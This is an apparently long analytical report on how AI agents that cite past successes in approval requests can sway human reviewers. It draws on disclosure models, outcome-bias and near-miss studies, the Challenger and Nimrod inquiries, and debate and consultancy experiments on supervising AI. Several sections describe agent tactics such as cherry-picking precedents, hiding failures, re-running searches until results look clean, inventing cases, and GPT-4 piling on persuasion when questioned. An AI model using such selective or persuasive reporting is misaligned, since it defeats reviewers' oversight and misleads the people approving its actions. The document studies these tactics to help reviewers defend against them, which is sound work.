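The bound is a cautious figure, higher than a best guess. A reviewer who started out thinking every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 42, or 2.4%. A reviewer who knew that the script was simple and well tested would put it lower. But caution is appropriate when failures are expensive. If a successful clean-up saves $500 and a failed one costs $100,000, the clean-up is worth running only if the failure rate is below about 0.5%. Bringing the upper bound down to that level would take about 600 runs without a failure.

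The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions have not changed. Forty clean-ups of the same test database are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40, because whatever made the first one safe probably made the others safe too. If the company has since moved its data to a new system, the old runs may be weak evidence about the next one. The calculation also assumes that someone could have noticed a failure. A clean-up that deletes records nobody needs until the annual audit will look successful for months.

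The 40 runs must also be all the comparable runs. If the agent made 50 and reported only the 40 that worked, the bound is meaningless.

### Three successes out of how many?

An agent can mislead a reviewer by choosing which cases to show, even when everything it reports is true. Suppose an action is either a safe kind that succeeds 90% of the time or a risky kind that succeeds 50% of the time. The reviewer cannot tell which kind it is and considers both equally likely. The agent then shows her three past cases, all successes.

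The three cases are useful evidence if someone drew them at random. A safe kind of action succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and a risky kind with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 5.83. The reviewer multiplies her odds by this ratio, so she moves from even odds to 5.83 to 1, or about an 85% chance that the action is of the safe kind.

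Now suppose the agent searched 20 past cases and picked three successes to show her. A safe kind would almost certainly have at least three successes among 20 cases. So would a risky kind, which would average ten and have fewer than three only about one time in 5,000. Since the agent could almost always find three successes either way, she learns almost nothing from them, and the probability stays at about 50%.

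| Past cases the agent could choose from | Chance that a safe kind supplies three successes | Chance that a risky kind does | Probability that the action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 12.5% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 50.0% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 94.5% | 51% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Choosing the cited successes from even five cases removes more than half of the gain in confidence, and choosing from ten removes nearly all of it. The reviewer is then about as confident as she was before reading them, so any good reason she had to think the action safe still holds.

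She needs the base rate, the share of all comparable past cases that ended well or badly, including those nobody cites. In this example, each success multiplies the odds of safety by 1.8 and each failure divides them by 5, so adding one omitted failure to three cited successes lowers the probability of safety from 85% to 54%. She would learn far more from the full record of 20 cases than from any three. Eighteen successes and two failures would put the odds above 1,500 to 1 in favour of the safe kind, although an agent trying to win approval might prefer to leave out the two failures.

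### What a sceptical reviewer should infer

A reviewer who knows that the agent chose the evidence can learn something from what is missing. In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. He can hide facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer can tell when he is hiding something.

The finance reviewer is in the buyer's position. She knows that there are 20 comparable cases but sees only three. If she assumed that the 17 hidden cases were about average, an agent with a better record would gain by showing all of it, and only agents with worse records would still hide cases. She should therefore lower her opinion of hidden cases. But then the best of the remaining agents would gain by showing theirs, and she should lower it again. This continues until she assumes the worst about anything hidden, at which point an agent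 has nothing to gain from hiding it.

Milgrom proves that in every equilibrium of the model, the buyer treats silence as bad news and the salesman discloses everything that matters. An equilibrium here is a stable combination of strategies in which the buyer also acts on whatever she learns. In practice, the reviewer should ask what happened in the other 17 cases and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to deny approval.

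But reading 20 cases takes time, and Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. If the agent presents its three closest precedents and the weakest involves a customer with only one outage, the reviewer can conclude that the other 17 are no closer than that one. But when cases are simply successes or failures, the reviewer learns nothing from this inference, because no case could be better than a success. A count ("18 of 20 succeeded") solves the problem and takes less time to read than three case summaries.

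### When the reviewer does not know how many cases there were

Milgrom's result depends on the buyer's ability to detect hidden facts. He suggested studying a salesman who holds an unknown number of facts, but left it to others. Someone reading an approval request usually doesn't know how many facts the agent holds. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can prove each result it discloses but cannot prove that it has disclosed everything. Similarly, when an agent links to three old cases, the reviewer can open each link and confirm that the case is real, but still not know whether there were others.

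*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) summarises what economists found when they relaxed the assumption. In a model by Dye and later Jung and Kwon, a sender may or may not hold a single piece of evidence. A sender with bad evidence stays silent, and the receiver cannot distinguish it from a sender with no evidence. So silence no longer proves bad news, and some bad news stays hidden.

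In the example of the safe and risky actions, suppose the reviewer thinks the agent is equally likely to have found only three comparable cases or 20, and it shows her three successes. The best she can do is average over the two possibilities, which gives about a 61% chance that the action is safe. Because of this scepticism, she trusts the agent too little if it showed her every case it had, since the chance should then be 85%, and too much if it picked the three successes from 20 cases.

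Gao finds the same pattern in a general model with large amounts of data. Senders with little data suffer from the receiver's suspicion even when they disclose all of it, while senders with a lot of data and a bad record benefit from leaving some out. Both effects grow with the receiver's uncertainty about how much data the sender has, and the advantage of withholding disappears as that uncertainty does. It is therefore worth asking how many cases the agent searched, even if the reviewer never looks at them.

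A list that includes a few failures may still be incomplete. In Gao's model, a sender with a bad record submits data that looks like a better sender's full record. Suppose a risky action has been tried 40 times, with 20 successes and 20 failures. An agent could report only 18 successes and two failures, which would look exactly like the complete record of a safe action tried 20 times. A reviewer who took this for the whole record would wrongly put the odds that the action is safe at more than 1,500 to 1.

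The disclosure models also leave out two problems with real agents. Milgrom's salesman cannot lie, but a language model can invent or misdescribe a case. And an agent has a reason to disclose failures only if reviewers penalise it for hiding them. People often overlook how the evidence in front of them was selected, so an agent that learned from their approvals would have no reason to stop hiding failures.

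But discounting every precedent would be a mistake. If the software returns the three closest matches whatever their outcomes, and the agent reports all three, then nobody has picked the successes. As long as closeness is unrelated to outcome, three successes justify the full 85%.

That changes if the agent can search again. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who can run extra experiments after seeing a first result and reveal only some of them. The receiver forms a "naive belief" if she takes the revealed results at face value, and a considered belief if she allows for results the sender may have concealed. An agent could do much the same as this sender by rewording its search whenever the results include a failure. If it can make up to five searches, each returning three different cases, and shows the first set that contains no failures, the reviewer's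 naive belief is still 85%, but the correct figure is about 67%.

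## How past success changes people's judgement of risk

The calculations in the previous section show what a reviewer should conclude from the cases an agent cites, but people may conclude something quite different. In most of the relevant experiments, which do not involve AI, people learn how a decision or a hazard turned out and then judge the decision or choose how much risk to take.

### The same decision, judged by its result

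Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the result gives no new information about whether the decision was sensible. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one, a physician decides that a man with chest pain should have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

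The students knew about the 8% risk in both versions, so the patient's death was no evidence that the physician had chosen badly. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher ratings to the decisions that ended well. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor way to tell whether a precedent swayed them.

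Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The effect was larger than in the original:

| Who decided to operate | Average rating if it succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, and they too rated the successes higher (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it should count, but they answered that question after giving their ratings and may have been defending them.

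Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither study had a group that heard no outcome. The gap could come entirely from people marking down failures. This matters because an agent seeking approval will usually cite a success, so the relevant comparison is with a request that cites no past case.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them. The students first said whether they would let the classmate make two further choices, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. They then learned that the classmate had drawn one card from each of two decks and had won either $20 both times or nothing both times, and they answered again.

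| Classmate's result | More willing to let the classmate choose | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won twice | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Lost twice | 5 | 20 | 30 |

A success can raise trust above its starting point, at least for about a third of people. It did so even when the winner had chosen badly. A classmate drew cards from two decks, one half red and half black and the other an unknown mix, and red cards won. Drawing a red card from the unknown deck was a reason to stay with it, and drawing a black card was a reason to switch. In the version that began with the unknown deck, the classmate switched either way, so the loser made the better choice. Yet of the 29 students, all of whom were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision-making, 13 became more willing to trust the winner and 12 became less willing to trust the loser.

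People also judge decisions by what would have happened otherwise. In another experiment, someone chose a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An agent could use the same effect by reminding the finance reviewer of a customer who left after she refused a discount.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is useful evidence when the judge knows less than the decision-maker. The finance reviewer usually knows little about the old customer, so she can reasonably treat the renewal as a small point in the discount's favour. But the experiments show that people give some weight even to outcomes that deserve none, which suggests that she would probably give the renewal too much.

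### When luck looks like success

A near-miss is an event that could easily have ended badly but, by luck, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a manager whose project succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one who failed.

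In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover that dust storms could damage. Everyone saw the same data on wheel failures, but one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. The paper's supplement shows that the two groups' screens were otherwise the same. The group that read the paragraph took more risk. A study of precedents needs a similar design, in which the groups differ only in whether they read a short account of the past.

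A perfectly rational operator might also take a little more risk after hearing about a safe storm. How much more depends on how much data the original failure rate was based on. If a 10% rate came from 100 failures in 1,000 tests, three safe storms would change it to 100 in 1,003, which is still almost 10%. If it came from one failure in ten tests, they would lower it to one in 13, or 7.7%.

Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well, because people felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A reviewer could therefore estimate the risk of a database clean-up correctly and still approve it too readily because the last one went well.

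Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, in which members of the public and professional risk analysts chose whether to buy flood insurance and whether to evacuate before a hurricane. In both groups, people with a past near-miss bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate. In the hurricane experiments reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who heard about a harmless near-miss took fewer precautions than people who heard nothing about the past.

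How a near-miss is described affects how much risk people take afterwards. According to the abstract of a 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people take more risk after a near-miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counters this. However, AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* reports that people who hear a near-miss described as dumb luck are only about as careful as people who hear of no near-miss at all. On that account, a frank description removes the false reassurance but doesn't make people more cautious than they would otherwise have been.

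Near misses can look like ordinary successes in an agent's decision records. Suppose a clean-up deletes the wrong table and an engineer restores it from a backup that someone happened to make an hour earlier. A record with a simple success flag would contain little more than "Completed, no data lost", which is true. The next reviewer would find this precedent reassuring, even though the data was saved only by luck.

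Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first missed, but the researchers found no sign that the false alarm made people less willing to evacuate for the second. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a summary by the Georgetown University McDonough School of Business, airlines became safer after accidents and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses without clear warning signs. Dangerous commands that happen to do no harm are probably like the near-misses without clear warning signs, because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

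### Challenger

Engineers and managers have also cited past successes to each other when lives were at stake. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, investigated the decision to launch.

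NASA already knew that hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the joint colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's management overruled its engineers. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management did this at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

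The dispute turned partly on which flights people counted. Among the flights with damaged O-rings, the joint temperature ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, so temperature did not seem to matter. The Rogers Commission then added the flights without damage:

| Joint temperature | Earlier flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

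If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven damaged ones. The managers looked only at the flights with problems, which left out the base rate. An agent that cites only successes makes the opposite selection but also leaves out the base rate.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, wrote an appendix titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. It describes how the standards in NASA's flight reviews gradually became less strict, because reviewers often accepted the argument that the shuttle had flown with the same risk before and survived. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only after losing a full radius, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the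 design did not allow for any erosion. He argued that the erosion was a sign of a problem nobody understood, so nobody could be sure it would stop at a third next time.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The flying record gave little evidence about which estimate was right. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% under the engineers' estimate and almost 100% under the managers'. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those 24 flights.

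The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of how the damage became acceptable. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. Each time engineers found damage, they analysed it, judged it tolerable and then expected similar damage on later flights. They mostly followed NASA's rules. As with the discount limit that rises two points at a time, each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

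In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, argued that Vaughan's focus on culture led her to overlook how managers used their power to override engineers who had objected. If Perrow is right, managers may have used the earlier flights more to justify a launch they already wanted than to persuade anyone that it was safe.

The record can't settle that disagreement because it shows that people at NASA offered past success as an argument and that others accepted it, but not whether they would have cancelled the launch without it. Challenger is also an extreme case, studied because it ended in disaster. Baron and Hershey remark that nobody sets up an inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Managers may have approved many launches with equally poor reasoning and others with sound reasoning, and an inquiry into one accident can't show the proportion.

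### Nimrod

Past success can also weaken a review before anyone uses it as an argument. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a large Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The document had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to prepare.

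*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. The people who worked on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems, the contractor, left open 40% of the hazards it had identified and left a further 30% unclassified. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the Ministry of Defence accepted the work with little review or challenge. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230.

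The fire risk came partly from equipment for refuelling in the air, which the RAF first fitted in 1982, during the Falklands War, so much of the 30-year record was for aircraft without it. There had also been a near-miss in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The Review considered that this should have been a wake-up call.

The flying record made a thorough check seem pointless, without anyone having to argue for approval. An agent with a long record of harmless requests could have the same effect on its reviewer without citing any of them. An experiment that compared requests with and without a cited precedent would not detect this effect, because the reviewer would have the same past experience with the agent in both conditions.

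But the Review blames poor work by individuals and organisations as well as the assumption of safety. One chapter describes how constant reorganisation and budget cuts, including a goal of cutting costs by 20% in five years, distracted the ministry from safety. A ministry under that pressure might have accepted a poor safety case for a new aircraft too. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" as one of about a dozen faults in the military's safety cases, along with excessive length and obscure language. The Review recommends calling safety cases "risk cases" instead, presumably so that their writers would start by looking for what could go wrong.

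### Showing people similar cases

Some AI systems explain their advice by pointing to a past case, which is the closest thing to an appeal to precedent in the research on explanations. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations with a system that advised on insulin doses for people with diabetes. Some of the 45 participants got only the advice, some got the advice with a rule giving the factor that decided it, and others got the advice with an example from a past situation.

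Rule-based and example-based explanations both made people more likely to follow the advice, even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than the advice alone. The rules slightly helped people identify which factor had determined the advice, but the examples did not.

This experiment is some of the most direct evidence that a cited case can cause overreliance. It gives little reason to think that past cases are especially persuasive, because a plain rule had a similar effect. But with only about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the effects of the case and the rule.

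Similar past cases have also improved people's decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people predict facts such as a person's occupation from a short biography, with advice from an AI. Some people saw which words or features had influenced the AI, while others saw similar past cases with the correct answer for each. Highlighted features increased overreliance, and people who saw past cases made better decisions than those who saw the features.

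Chen's and van der Waa's results are compatible if the effect depends on whether the cases can count against the advice. Chen's participants saw the correct answers to similar cases, and those answers sometimes differed from the AI's recommendation, which was a useful warning. In van der Waa's experiment, the examples were meant to justify the advice. A sales agent that retrieves the three most similar discounts and reports what happened to each customer is more like Chen's system, while one that picks a case to support its proposal is more like van der Waa's. Neither experiment tested cases that the system had chosen to persuade someone, so the effect of such cases on real reviewers could be worse than either result suggests.

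### Judges who cite precedent

Judges should be more responsive to precedent than almost anyone, since following it is part of their job. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested this with 32 US federal judges, who each spent 55 minutes on an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The study varied whether a weak precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, though the defendant's personal characteristics were legally irrelevant.

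The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and did not mention those characteristics.

With about 16 judges on each side of a comparison, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 35 points, so the study could have missed a precedent effect of 20 or 30 points. That is less likely given a much larger study, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), which gave a similar case to 299 judges in seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent. The effect of sympathy is less certain. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and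 found that sympathy made no difference, with at best weak evidence that the law did.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

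The most likely reason is that the model and the students had learned law mainly from legal writing, where precedent is the official reason for a decision. Spamann and Klöhn's judges also gave that kind of reason, whatever had actually influenced them. A model trained on judges' opinions learns how judges justify their decisions, which may be a poor guide to how they reach them. Experienced judges also know that they can usually distinguish a weak precedent from the case in front of them, and may feel freer to do so than a student who expects a grade. Posner and Saran conclude more broadly in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges without trying to replicate them.

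This suggests that an automated reviewer might give a precedent cited in an approval request more weight than a human reviewer would. GPT-4o is an old model and this was one case, so the difference could be smaller now. A company that replaced its finance reviewer with a language model would still have good reason to test how the model responds to precedents, instead of assuming it would respond as she did.

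The judges' results also make approval logs harder to interpret. If the finance reviewer writes "approved, consistent with last year's exception", the precedent may have persuaded her, or she may have decided on other grounds and cited it because it was the easiest reason to write down.

### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of citing a past case in an agent's approval request. The closest experiments each differ from such a test in at least one important way, so they can support a guess about the direction of the effect but not its size.

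Dillon and Tinsley's rover experiment is the closest in design to an agent citing past cases to get approval, but the paragraph describing a near miss came from the researchers, who gained nothing if participants took the risk. A reviewer who knows that the agent wants her approval might give the same paragraph less weight, although people are often bad at allowing for how someone selected the evidence. Van der Waa's experiment measured whether people followed a machine's advice when it was wrong, but its participants were choosing a dose, not deciding whether to let a program act.

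There is fairly good evidence that the rationale "it worked last time" makes people feel safer and take more risk, even when the earlier success was luck. There is much less evidence that "someone approved this before" influences people. The judges had a precedent of roughly that kind, and it hardly affected their decisions. But they were independent, had plenty of time, and had nobody above them who would mind if they disagreed.

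The participants in these experiments had no boss to answer to, but a finance reviewer may have to explain herself if she refuses a discount like the one the vice president approved. The precedent could therefore change her decision without changing her opinion of the discount.

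## Questioning the agent and hearing an opposing case

A finance reviewer who doubts the vice president's precedent can ask the agent how similar the two customers were, or have a colleague or a second AI system argue against the discount. Questioning the agent gives her more information from the same source, whereas an opponent has a reason to look for what the agent left out.

### Staff who challenged GPT-4

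Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied how GPT-4 responded when staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned its advice. The staff analysed a fictional company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the model kept to its original recommendation when people challenged it. It first added supporting statistics and analysis. If the user persisted, it apologised, flattered the user and gave new assurances of effort and openness. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, restated logic and friendly "we" language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model sometimes gave users large amounts of data they had not requested.

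If a finance reviewer asked about the earlier customer, a sales agent that behaved this way might respond with an apology, four more precedents and a forecast of lost revenue. The reviewer would have more to read but still wouldn't know whether the two customers were alike.

Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Walsh gives 72 people, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Both could be right if 244 people did the exercise and 72 of them tried to check the model's output, but neither author says so.

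A bigger limitation is that the reported results cover what the model wrote, not what the staff then decided. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, says that a person may be persuaded or just worn down. Walsh doesn't report how many people adopted a bad recommendation, or how many would have adopted it without asking questions. The study was also observational. People probably pushed back hardest when they disagreed most, so the longest arguments may differ from the others in ways besides the amount of pushback.

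Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the exercise may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model wasn't necessarily misleading anyone by standing by its recommendation.

An agent should defend a sound request, but its defence helps a reviewer only if it is less likely to defend a bad one. Always backing down would be as unhelpful as never doing so. Suppose 5% of an agent's requests are harmful and it stands by 90% of the harmless ones when questioned. If it also stands by 90% of the harmful ones, the chance that a request it defends is harmful is still 5%. If it stands by only 10% of the harmful ones, that chance falls to about 0.6%. The BCG accounts suggest that GPT-4's defences mostly didn't help distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, but the accounts don't compare its replies about the two.

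There is little direct evidence on whether questioning newer models works better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports preliminary tests in which an automated judge could question a Qwen3.5 model between rounds of argument. The questions had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. Other experiments, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, have compared letting people question an adviser with letting them hear both sides.

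### Consultancy and debate

An approval request resembles an experimental setup called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual design. The experimenter assigns the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge can ask questions but knows much less than the adviser, just as the finance reviewer knows less than the agent about the old case.

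In debate, a second adviser argues for the opposing answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Each adviser wins by convincing the judge, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, an adviser does best by telling the truth.

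The judge needs only to see who is right about the point in dispute, not to know the answer beforehand. If the sales agent claims three outages and its opponent produces an incident log showing one, the finance reviewer can settle the matter by checking the log. But this works only if the opponent is better at refuting false claims than at casting doubt on true ones. If it can make any claim look doubtful, the judge learns very little from its objections.

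Michael and colleagues tested the idea with 19 people, 12 of them student debaters, who took turns as advisers and judges. The judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories that they could not read. The advisers had the full story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. A judge could stop whenever she liked and gave a probability for each answer. Her score was:

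S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of times she continued the session. A judge who continues twice and then stops scores about −0.25 if she assigned the right answer 90%, and about −3.4 if she assigned it 10%. The rule rewards judges for reporting their uncertainty honestly and lowers the score slightly for each continuation, so they have to weigh accuracy against time, as a reviewer does.

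Later experiments used language models as the advisers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared models of different strengths. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Cells below with two figures show the judges' accuracy before and after hearing the advisers.

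| Experiment | Advisers | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No clear difference from consultancy | No clear difference from debate |
| Khan and colleagues | Models of varying strength | Better with more persuasive debaters | Worse with stronger consultants |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
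| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In Michael's experiment, debates were also shorter than consultancies and used 61% as much quoted evidence. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy several months after it started collecting debates.

More skilled advisers seem to make consultancy more dangerous. Michael and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4 with human advisers raised accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the errors in human consultancy, and a more skilled adviser would presumably do this more often. In debate, 46% of errors occurred because the honest adviser missed a useful argument or quotation, which a more skilled adviser would do less often.

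Khan and colleagues similarly found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, whether or not the consultants were right. They explain that when a judge sees no contrary evidence, she can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. The finance reviewer has the same difficulty when the agent chooses the precedents.

### What one adviser did to people's judgement

Rahman and colleagues report their results in enough detail to separate sensitivity from the rejection threshold. Each judge first gave her own answer, then questioned GPT-4o over three rounds while it argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again. Pooling their 448 consultancy sessions gives:

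| | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the consultant's answer when it was right | 62% | 84% |
| Judge agreed with the consultant's answer when it was wrong | 39% | 63% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Threshold, c | 0.01 | 0.66 |

The consultant raised agreement by 22 points when it was right and by 23 points when it was wrong. Even though people could ask it questions, they became much more willing to accept what it said and hardly better at telling good advice from bad. The hypothetical reviewer in the 1,000-request example showed almost the same pattern. The figures are rough because most people judged several claims, but the shift in c is large.

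When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judges who had started with the right answer kept it. Among those with mainstream views on COVID-19, the figure was 39.5%, so knowing roughly what scientists think about the disease did little to protect judges from a plausible argument about a particular claim.

In debate, accuracy rose to 70.1%. If judges had no general preference for either debater, that corresponds to a d' of about 1.05, up from about 0.67 before the debate. Debate helped mainly because fewer judges abandoned correct answers. Among judges who started with low confidence in a correct answer, 40.7% abandoned it after consultancy and 11.8% after debate. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who began with the wrong answer. Its 4.7-point advantage over consultancy in this group was not statistically significant, and consultancy corrected slightly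 more of those who had been confident.

Carro's result is less dramatic than it looks. The debate group began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though about half the participants held the correct general view of their subject. A debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised the group's score to about 50%. Judging by the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. The debate group's final 57.6% therefore has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way and is not, on its own, clearly better than guessing.

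Other people in the same project read debates before discussing them in groups. Pooling their results with the first group's gives a more convincing accuracy of 61.3% after the debate. The comparison with consultancy is still weak because the nine-point gap between the final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges, giving more weight to confident answers. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

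### Advisers who are usually right

Consultancy experiments may exaggerate the danger, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and most real agents are far more reliable. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, while a reviewer who always believed an agent that is right on 99 requests in 100 would score 99%. The experimenter also orders the consultant to defend wrong answers, and an agent choosing its own proposals might seldom defend one.

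In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A GPT model from 2023 had answered exactly three of the four correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They gave their own answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again.

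People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's own 75%. They would have done better by accepting every answer. The report gives enough counts to work out how they treated right and wrong advice, and the rates are close to Rahman's:

| | Adviser was right | People ended with the adviser's answer when it was right | People ended with the adviser's answer when it was wrong |
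|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 49% of the time | 84% | 63% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% of the time | about 82% | 63% |

The close match is partly luck, because the questions and models were different. But it is evidence that consultancy does not greatly exaggerate how often people accept a given piece of bad advice. It does exaggerate how often they receive bad advice. An agent that makes one harmful request in 100 will cause fewer wrongful approvals than one that makes 50 in 100, but its reviewer may be no better at catching a harmful request, and might well be worse after 99 harmless ones.

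Questioning helped some of Recchia's participants. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. Questioning exposed the error in another 40, about a fifth of the 192, where people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the model told them, or both.

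These people had more help than most reviewers get. The instructions suggested asking for specific facts before an overall answer, and testing each possible answer in a separate conversation. For example, a finance reviewer who asks what the earlier contract promised after an outage gets a claim she can compare with the contract, whereas asking "Are you sure this case is similar?" gives the agent a chance to argue.

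Half of Recchia's participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before asking questions. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their stated probabilities were less accurate on average. The researchers had not planned the analysis of cases where the model was wrong, so the higher accuracy in those cases needs another test.

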